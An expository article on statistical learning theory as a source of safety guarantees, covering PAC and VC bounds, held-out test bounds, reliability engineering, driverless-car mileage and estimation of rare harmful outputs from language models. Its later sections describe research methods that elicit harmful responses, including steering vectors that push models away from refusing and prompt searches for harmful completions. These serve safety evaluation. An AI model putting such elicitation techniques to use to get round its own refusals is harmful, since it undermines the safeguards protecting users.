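# Generalization bounds from statistical learning theory as safety guarantees

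## What a generalization bound says

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how often a learned model will fail on new data, given how it did on a sample. These theorems come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what we can conclude from a finite set of examples about cases outside it. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid much of the field's foundation around 1970, in work on pattern recognition. Leslie Valiant, working in computer science, developed a closely related framework in 1984.

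Nobody writes the rules inside a trained model, so nobody can check them line by line. A developer who wants to claim that a model errs at most once in a thousand uses has to argue from cases on which the model has already been run. A generalization bound makes that argument rigorous under certain conditions. The mathematics is not in doubt, so whether the bound can serve as a safety guarantee depends mostly on those conditions.

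### Risk, empirical risk and the i.i.d. assumption

Suppose a company wants a filter that labels each of its chatbot's outputs safe or unsafe before a user sees it. Reviewers label n past outputs by hand, and a learning algorithm uses those examples to pick one filter from a set of candidates. The set is called the hypothesis class, H, and each candidate is a hypothesis.

The filter's risk is its expected loss on a fresh example from a stated distribution D. With 0-1 loss, which assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, risk is the probability that the filter mislabels the next output. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but the company can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on its sample. A filter that mislabels 30 of 10,000 sampled outputs has an empirical risk of 0.3%. A company that worries only about missing unsafe outputs can instead assign a loss of 1 to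 those misses and 0 to false alarms, and the theorems below still apply.

We can infer risk from empirical risk only by assuming something about where the examples came from. The standard assumption is that they are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution D. Messages picked at random from the chatbot's logs come close to this, but fifty consecutive messages from one conversation do not, because a filter that misclassifies the first will probably misclassify the rest. The fifty together therefore carry little more information than one. In the lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues also assume that the model will later run on data from the same distribution. They call the assumptions "strong" and add that no meaningful guarantee from a finite sample is possible without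 some assumptions.

### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes of rules a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. The paper defines learnability for classes of programs that recognise a concept, using one adjustable number, here called k. A class is learnable if a single algorithm meets two conditions for every program f in the class and every distribution over the cases where f answers yes. First, with probability at least 1 − 1/k, the algorithm produces a program g that never answers yes where f does not, and that misses at most a fraction 1/k of the cases where f answers yes. Second, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in k and in the size of the problem.

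This is a demanding standard for a filter. If "safe" is the yes answer, the filter must never pass an unsafe output and may only occasionally hold back a safe one. Valiant could require one-sided error because the classes of logical formulas in the paper permit it. He also sketches a two-sided version for other cases and notes that two separate parameters would be more precise than one.

Later authors adopted both changes, and many of them set running time aside to study the statistical question alone. In the form that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, uses, a learning algorithm with n examples succeeds at error tolerance ε and confidence parameter δ if:

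for every distribution D, and every target rule in H, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, the learned hypothesis has risk at most ε.

The name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, follows the two parameters, with δ behind "probably" and ε behind "approximately".

Because "for every distribution" comes after the choice of n, the company need not know what its traffic looks like, and the same sample size suffices for a banking assistant and a games site. "With probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the sample, not to the outputs that the filter will later judge. If the company repeatedly drew a new sample and trained a new filter, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would produce a filter whose risk exceeds ε. In practice the company does this once, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe the user of such a bound as betting that the one sample in hand is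 not among the bad ones. The risk in "risk at most ε" is an average over D.

### The union bound and a finite class

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proves a bound in a few lines for the case where H is finite and the chosen filter made no mistakes on the sample.

A fixed bad filter, meaning a candidate whose risk exceeds ε, labels a single random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore labels n independent examples all correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). This is the step that needs independence, because otherwise the probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

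H may hold many bad filters, each with its own small chance of a lucky streak. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad filters, so the chance that any of them gets through the sample without a mistake is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

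ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in H that makes no errors on the sample has risk at most this ε. The bound covers all such filters at once, so it holds however the algorithm chose among them. Textbooks usually also assume realizability, meaning that some filter in H has zero risk. This only ensures that H contains a filter that makes no errors on the sample, so a company that already has one doesn't need the assumption.

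Now let each filter be a program of exactly 100 bits, so that |H| = 2^100 and ln|H| = 69.3. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05,

ε = (69.3 + 3.0) / 10,000 = 0.0072,

or about 0.7%. The sizes behind this result are extreme. One filter with a 0.72% failure rate survives 10,000 examples with a probability of about 4 in 10^32. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates, and the product of the two numbers is 5%.

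Demanding higher confidence barely loosens the bound. Cutting δ a thousandfold, to 0.00005, raises ε only from 0.72% to 0.79%. Program length has a larger effect. Each extra bit adds (ln 2)/n, and at about 14,400 bits the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous, since the company knew that much without data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that a model with p adjustable parameters, each stored in 64 bits, belongs to a class of at most 2^(64p) hypotheses. By that count, with 10,000 examples the bound becomes vacuous at about 225 parameters, which suggests why bounds of this kind fail for large neural networks.

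### Hoeffding's inequality and uniform convergence

Most real filters make some mistakes on their samples, so the proof for them starts with Hoeffding's inequality instead. For a single filter fixed before anyone looked at the data, and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that risk and empirical risk differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two differ by at most 1.4 percentage points with probability at least 95%.

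The company did look at the data, so it has to pay for its choice by applying the union bound over H again. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

|risk − empirical risk| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Uniform convergence means that empirical risk is close to risk for every model in the class at once. For the 100-bit filters, the gap is at most 6.0 points, so a filter that mislabelled 2% of the sample has a risk of at most 8%.

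That is much worse than 0.7%, because the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Narrowing it to 0.72 points would take about 700,000 examples instead of 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it must also hold for a filter that is wrong half the time, whose number of mistakes varies widely from sample to sample. That number varies much less for a filter that is almost never wrong. Refinements such as Bernstein's inequality use this low variance to recover part of the difference when the filter makes few mistakes.

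Learning theorists call the setting without a perfect target agnostic. Their usual standard of success there is relative, requiring the learned hypothesis to have risk at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in H. Uniform convergence guarantees this for an algorithm that minimises empirical risk, with ε equal to twice the gap. The chosen filter's true risk can exceed its empirical risk by up to one gap, and the best filter's empirical risk can exceed its true risk by up to another. For the 100-bit filters, the total is 12 points. The relative standard is weak as a safety standard. If the best filter in H mislabels a fifth of all outputs, a learned filter that mislabels slightly more than a fifth still meets it. The company needs a bound on the absolute risk, which uniform convergence also provides as empirical risk plus the gap.

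### Shattering and the VC dimension

Many natural classes are infinite. Suppose the filter computes a harm score for each output and flags everything above a cutoff. The cutoff can be any real number, so ln|H| is infinite and neither formula gives a useful bound. But when 10,000 outputs are sorted by score, the cutoff can fall in only 10,001 places, so the class produces at most 10,001 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings of that sample.

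The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this kind of poverty. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label the set in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Small cases show how it works:

- Thresholds have d = 1. A cutoff can flag or pass any single output. Given two outputs with different scores, no cutoff flags the lower and passes the higher.
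- Intervals, which flag scores inside a band, have d = 2. A band can pick out both, either or neither of two scores. With three scores it cannot take in the outer two and leave out the middle one.
- Half-planes have d = 3. Here the filter uses two scores per output and flags everything on one side of a straight line. A line can split three points that do not lie in a row in all eight ways. Any four points fall into two groups whose spans cross or overlap, and no line separates those groups.

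Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, as Blumer and colleagues note. VC dimension often tracks the number of adjustable parameters in this way, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a classifier built on a sine wave whose frequency is its only adjustable parameter. Its VC dimension is infinite because a high enough frequency can fit any labelling of suitably placed points.

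The Sauer-Shelah lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently, turns d into a count. On n points, with n larger than d + 1, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d

labellings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. Up to n = d the number may double with every new point. Beyond that it grows only like a polynomial of degree d. For half-planes and 10,000 outputs the limit is about 1.7 × 10^11, against roughly 10^3010 conceivable labellings. Its logarithm is at most d ln(en/d), which is of the order of d ln(n/d) and comes to 27 in this case. This is the quantity that replaces ln|H|.

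The replacement takes one more idea, because the union bound needs a list of candidates that does not depend on the data, and the list of distinct labellings does depend on which outputs the company happened to draw. Blumer and colleagues, building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis, imagine a second sample of the same size. If a bad filter has a clean record on the first sample, then more likely than not it makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the second. The probability that some bad filter fools the company is therefore at most twice the probability of this lopsided pattern, with no mistakes in one half and at least εn/2 in the other. Now hold the 2n outputs fixed and shuffle them at random between the halves. A given set of j mistakes lands entirely in the second half with probability at most 2^(−j). The lemma limits the number of labellings of the 2n outputs, and the union bound runs over those.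 With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with a clean record has risk at most

ε = (2/n) · ( d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ) ).

For half-planes, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives a bound of 0.96%. That is only slightly larger than the bound for a finite class of 100-bit programs, even though the class of half-planes is infinite.

These bounds hold for every data distribution, including the worst case. Rademacher complexity is a more fine-grained measure. It measures how well a class can fit random labels on the actual sample, so it gives smaller bounds when the class fits them poorly.

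### How many examples learning takes

The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples that suffices to reach a given ε and δ, whatever the distribution. Blumer and colleagues show that any algorithm which returns a hypothesis from H with no mistakes on the sample needs at most

max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For half-planes, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 24,800. The formula is a convenient simplification and overshoots: the inequality behind it, as above, gets below 1% with 10,000. In the other direction, they prove that no algorithm of any kind can manage with fewer than ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, here 297. The truth for half-planes lies somewhere in that wide range. For thresholds a direct argument in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David needs only 369 examples where the general formula asks for about 8,300, so a certificate built on the general theorem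 can be more than twenty times as expensive as the problem requires.

For decades the best general upper and lower bounds also differed by a factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke removed it, proving that the optimal sample complexity is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Hanneke's algorithm takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. Simpler methods do as well. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proves this for bagging, a standard technique that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a vote. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves it for a vote among three classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the data. Some algorithms that merely fit the sample perfectly do not achieve this rate.

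In the agnostic setting, the denominator has ε² instead of ε, and plain empirical risk minimisation is already optimal, as Zou (2026) recounts in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles the rates in between, for classes whose best member has a small but nonzero risk. All these results show how the amount of data needed scales with d and ε but leave constant factors open, so they are less useful to a company that wants a number for one filter.

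A finite VC dimension is thus sufficient for PAC learning, and it is also necessary. To see why, suppose that H shatters some set of 2n outputs, that D is uniform over that set, and that the learner receives n examples, which cover at most half of the set. Since H contains every labelling of the set, the labels in the examples carry no information about the rest, and the learner's guesses for the unseen outputs will be wrong half the time on average over the possible targets. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make this precise in their no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that for every learner there is a target in H on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learned hypothesis has risk of at least 1/8. If the VC dimension is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, so the argument applies however large n is. Finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and PAC learnability are equivalent for binary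 classification.

The impossibility result rules out a guarantee that one sample size is enough for every target and every distribution, but learning can still succeed in particular cases. Blumer and colleagues mention unions of intervals on a line, a class with infinite VC dimension. A simple algorithm works well on this class when the target has few intervals. The required sample size grows with the number of intervals, which the user would have to know or assume.

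### The conditions behind "at most ε"

The claim "this model errs at most ε of the time" follows from the formulas above only if all of the following are true.

- The sample consists of independent draws from one distribution D.
- The model in use meets inputs from that same D, and "of the time" means on average over D.
- The labels are right, and the loss counts the failures that matter.
- Someone fixed H, or its VC dimension, without looking at the sample, and H includes every model that training could have returned, along with the variants that people tried on the same data and dropped.
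- The value of ε comes from the formula that fits the record. A model with no mistakes on the sample may use the 1/n formulas. Any other model must add the gap to its empirical risk.
- The sample in hand is not one of the misleading ones. Nobody can check this, and δ limits only how often it happens.

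## Held-out tests and how low a failure rate they can certify

The bounds in the previous section loosen as the hypothesis class grows, because the same examples are used to choose the model and to measure it. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data before training, using one part to train the model and keeping the other as a held-out test set that nobody touches until the model is final. The bound then has to hold for only one model, so it doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the VC dimension or the training method.

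### The test-set bound

Suppose the finished model has an unknown risk p and makes k errors on n independent test examples. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of k errors or fewer is

C(n,0)(1 − p)^n + C(n,1) p(1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

This probability falls as p rises, and the test-set bound is the value of p at which it reaches δ. If the true risk were above this bound, a result this good would have a probability below δ, so the bound fails only in the luckiest fraction δ of possible tests. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this inversion of the binomial tail in 1934. John Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) recommended it to machine learning researchers in place of the usual error rate plus or minus a few standard errors, a margin that shrinks to zero when a model makes no errors,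 however small the test.

The filter from the previous section mislabelled 30 of 10,000 outputs. If those outputs had been held out, the test-set bound on its risk would be 0.41% with δ = 0.05. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound of 1.5% for the same data.

With no errors at all, only the first term remains. Setting (1 − p)^n = δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

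Zero failures in n trials shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3 when δ = 0.05. It is the finite-class formula from the previous section with |H| = 1. Ten thousand examples without a failure give a bound of 0.03%, compared with 0.72% for the class of 100-bit filters.

As with the finite-class bound, lowering the tolerated failure rate increases the required sample much faster than raising the confidence does. Going from 95% confidence to 99.9999% multiplies the sample by 4.6, whereas dividing the tolerated failure rate by a thousand multiplies it by a thousand. At 95% confidence, a claim of at most one failure in a million takes 3 million failure-free samples, and a service that answers a billion queries a day could meet that claim and still fail 1,000 times a day. To certify an average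 of at most one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion failure-free samples. For a system that runs continuously, the developer counts hours instead of samples. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Such a test also rejects many good models. A model whose true failure rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. After one failure, the same sample certifies a failure rate of only 1.6 in a million. If the developer repairs the fault, the repaired model is a new model, and the trial count restarts from zero.

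### What reliability engineers concluded

Software engineers worked through these numbers in the early 1990s, and their conclusions also apply to learned models. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the average 0-1 loss over the inputs met in operation is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

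*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. Its first failure would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

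Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability growth models could avoid the long testing time. These models use the record of successive bug fixes to predict the failure rate of the latest version. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would reach its target failure rate after 23 fixes. But even if the trend continued that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

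Their one favourable case is a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days, because it has few chances to fail during a mission. An AI system that makes a few grave decisions a year, in situations that testers can simulate quickly, would also qualify. Butler and Finelli caution that deciding whether an answer was correct often takes longer than producing it.

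Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with the test results. If a program has run for t hours without failure, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). The program therefore has an even chance of surviving another t hours, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion. Prior beliefs can make up for a shorter test only if they already support the conclusion. For example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that before the test begins.

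Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could justify so strong a prior. A good track record adds little. If all n earlier products of a development method met their targets, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Extended debugging brings diminishing returns, because it first removes the faults that cause frequent failures. In the data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

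Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is right. The oracle's reliability matters a great deal for language models, where the oracle is usually another model. If this judge detects only half of all failures, 3 million apparently clean samples certify a failure rate of at most two in a million instead of one in a million. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, somebody has to review 300 false alarms before calling the sample clean.

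In the same article they deny having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, and they give more weight to evidence about how probable it is that a program contains no faults at all. A small program with a correctness proof might need little testing to justify a high probability that it is fault-free. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find for anyone to suppose that a model has none.

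### Driverless cars

The best-known application of the rule of three to a learned system is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

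*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* includes an exchange from an engineers' mailing list in which someone objects that 100 cars is an arbitrary number, and that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a release, so the evidence that they are safe enough to release would come too late to inform that decision.

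In September 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo published data on more than 270 million miles without a human driver, through the end of June. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 2.9 deaths over that distance. Ten years after the RAND report, one company has roughly matched the report's smallest mileage figure for deaths, 275 million miles. That figure is enough only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes over the period, as Strigini says in a passage quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo has since added cities and a new generation of its driving system, and strictly, the miles would have to be counted separately for each new version.

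The same mileage is strong evidence about more frequent events. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes where the benchmark predicted about 1,025. On its data page, which covers about 221 million miles through March 2026, Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 where the benchmark predicted about 50. The upper bound for a count of 3 is 7.75 at 95% confidence, so Waymo's rate of serious crashes is at most about 16% of the human rate if the benchmark is right. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a lower rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. On these figures, human drivers have a serious crash every few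 million miles and a death about every 90 million, so comparing death rates takes far more miles than comparing rates of serious crashes.

### Using a test set more than once

The test-set bound applies to a model that was final before the test. If a developer tests several finished models and keeps the best, the union bound gives a valid but modestly looser guarantee. With 1,000 candidates, δ/1,000 replaces δ, and n tests without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 9.9/n instead of 3/n.

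The damage is much worse when each result influences the next model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 test examples, half of them labelled safe, and 1,000 useless models that label every input by a coin toss. The developer tests each model, reverses those that score below 50%, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each model now agrees with the test labels slightly more than half the time by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set but 50% on any other data. A naive test-set bound would put its error rate at no more than 41%.

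Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise the score is doing the same thing slowly. The union bound still applies if it covers every model that the test results could have led to. A thousand answers of "above half" or "below half" can lead to 2^1000 final models, which widens the margin to about 19 points and raises the certified figure to 59%, a valid but vacuous bound.

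The surest remedy is a fresh test set for the final model. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed an alternative called Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst reuse held-out data by controlling access to it. When the analyst asks for a model's score, the algorithm compares the model's scores on the training and held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times. The required size of the held-out set grows only with the logarithm of the total number of requests and with about the square root of the number that exposed overfitting. In an experiment on data with random labels, ordinary reuse of the held-out set gave accuracies above 60%, while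 Thresholdout gave about 50%, the true value.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) examined how much reuse matters in practice, using two image collections whose test sets researchers had reused for years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Reuse should have hurt the newest models most, because they had the longest history of tuning behind them, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each gain on the old test set came with a larger gain on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. This is reassuring about reuse but still a problem for certificates, because a test-set bound on ImageNet allows a margin of about one point at most,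 and a small, unintended change in how people collected the images lowered accuracy by more than ten times as much.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Plain sampling with n samples gives almost no information about a failure much rarer than 1/n. If a model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts on average, 500 samples will contain no harmful responses 95% of the time. Two techniques from physics and engineering can estimate such rates with far fewer samples than plain sampling needs.

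Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate by sampling from an altered model that fails more often and reweighting the results. If p is the original model and q the altered one, each harmful response x from q counts as p(x)/q(x), and each harmless response counts as 0. The average over all samples equals, in expectation, the original model's failure rate, provided q can produce every response that p can. The method suits language models because the probability of a response is the product of token probabilities that the model computes. If the altered model fails half the time and the original once in 10,000, then 500 samples yield about 250 harmful responses with an average weight of 1/5,000. But a single estimate can be far too low, with no sign of the error in the sample, if q seldom produces the kind of harmful response that p favours.

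Splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. A tester scores outputs by severity, keeps the worst tenth of a first batch, generates variations that stay above that level, keeps the worst tenth of those, and so on. If the target lies six levels up, its estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate takes six batches instead of several million samples. Splitting requires a score that rises as outputs approach failure, so it doesn't work on a model that behaves perfectly until a particular password appears.

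In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made a first attempt to estimate how often transformers of one, two and four layers would rank a chosen token as their top prediction on inputs from a specified distribution. They chose tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which they had measured with billions of brute-force runs, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling over inputs did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Both beat plain sampling.

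*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both families. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the leading activation method tended to overestimate because it treats parts of the activation as independent when they are not. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the activations. They also devised a scoring rule that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. With roughly symmetric penalties, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. With heavy penalties for underestimation, the older activation method could score better because of its upward bias. An auditor worried about catastrophe might well prefer that bias, but it does not guarantee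 that an estimate is an upper bound on the true probability.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues studied full-size chatbots at the scale of deployment. For each query in a test set, they estimated the probability that it elicits a given harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they extrapolated this trend to forecast the highest probability in a set up to 1,000 times larger. The forecast depends on the trend continuing beyond the data.

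The probability of a harmful answer to a single query can itself be very small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

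To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues built unsafe versions of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. They sampled from these versions and reweighted the results. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near 10⁻⁴. The brute-force check used 10,000 samples, so it cannot confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is limited evidence about similar wordings.

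In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) held the randomness of the output fixed and varied the prompt. Their method, RARETRAP, uses a second language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, then uses splitting to reach increasingly severe responses. Because it needs no access to the tested model's internals, they could run it on two commercial systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as ten open models. They tested for runaway length and degenerate repetition, but tested the commercial systems only for runaway length. The method produced an estimate with as few as 200 evaluations. Users do not write prompts this way, and Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

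### Proved bounds from below and from above

None of these methods yields a certificate. Each produces an estimate that is good if the altered model, the severity score or the extrapolated curve suits the failures being estimated, but no theorem limits the error if it does not. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Wu and Hilton and of Erik Jones and colleagues in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, and try to prove a bound instead.

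One method computes a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. It treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, and searches the tree for harmful branches. The model's token probabilities give the exact probability of reaching each harmful branch, and the sum over those found so far can't exceed the true probability of harm. The search uses a guess about which internal activations signal harm, but a bad guess can only weaken the bound, not make it false. Unlike the other bounds in this section, this one has no δ, because it involves no random sampling.

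In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Using their search with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, they proved that the probability of harm was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ at one common setting. Plain sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful, and its Clopper-Pearson upper bound was 4.9%, about what 73 clean responses give. The rule of three becomes 3.7/n here because they bound the rate on both sides at once. The true probability lies between the lower and upper bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

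A proved lower bound on the failure rate can show that a model is dangerous. At a billion such requests a day, a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ means at least 600 harmful responses. A lower bound cannot show that a model is safe, because a search that misses existing harm returns zero, just as it would if there were no harm. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which the search does not improve. Lowering the upper bound to 6 × 10⁻⁷ by sampling would take about 6 million responses with no harmful ones among them.

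Importance sampling is also subject to this limit. To guarantee that the samples can include anything the original model might do, a tester can draw a fraction α of them from the original and the rest from the altered model. If none of the n samples is harmful, the proved upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(αn), which is worse than the 3/n from plain sampling. More generally, when each response is improbable and the tester knows nothing about where the harmful ones lie, almost any choice of n evaluations can miss a set of harmful responses with total probability ε unless n is of the order of 1/ε. An upper bound much below 3/n therefore requires further knowledge of the model or its failures.

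## Why classical bounds say nothing about large neural networks

A held-out test uses labelled examples that could have gone into training. Bounds for a whole hypothesis class don't need held-out examples, because they are calculated from the training examples, but they are vacuous for large neural networks.

### The arithmetic

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a class of at most 2^(16 billion) models, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. If the network makes no errors on its n training examples, the finite-class bound on its risk is about 11 billion divided by n. This bound is vacuous until n passes 11 billion, and it reaches 1% at 1.1 trillion examples. If the network makes some training errors, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and bounding the gap between training error and risk at one percentage point takes 55 trillion examples. Developers train language models on trillions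 of tokens (words or pieces of words), but tokens from one document are not independent, as both bounds require, and the largest models have far more than a billion parameters.

The VC dimension gives no better result. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that with W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W, so it can exceed the number of parameters. Their construction stores the labels of several points in the binary digits of a single parameter, and later layers read out the right digit. Their formula gives an eight-layer network with a million parameters that shatters more than 10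 million points. Under the VC bound from the first section, certifying a risk of 1% for that network would require about 30 billion images, while the ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million.

A sharper proof could not close a gap of this size, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that the learner fails on some target in a class this rich. A bound that holds for every target and every distribution has to be large enough to cover that case.

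### Networks that fit random labels

These figures describe what a network could represent, and training might use only a small part of that capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with 1.6 million parameters and no regularization (techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise). It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 86% on the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training images but only 10% on the test images, no better than guessing.

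This result shows that a bound is uninformative if it depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training error, because all three were the same in both runs. The network trained on random labels has a risk of 90%, so a valid bound must be at least 90%. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, whose risk is about 14%. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are also uninformative, because the class fitted random labels perfectly.

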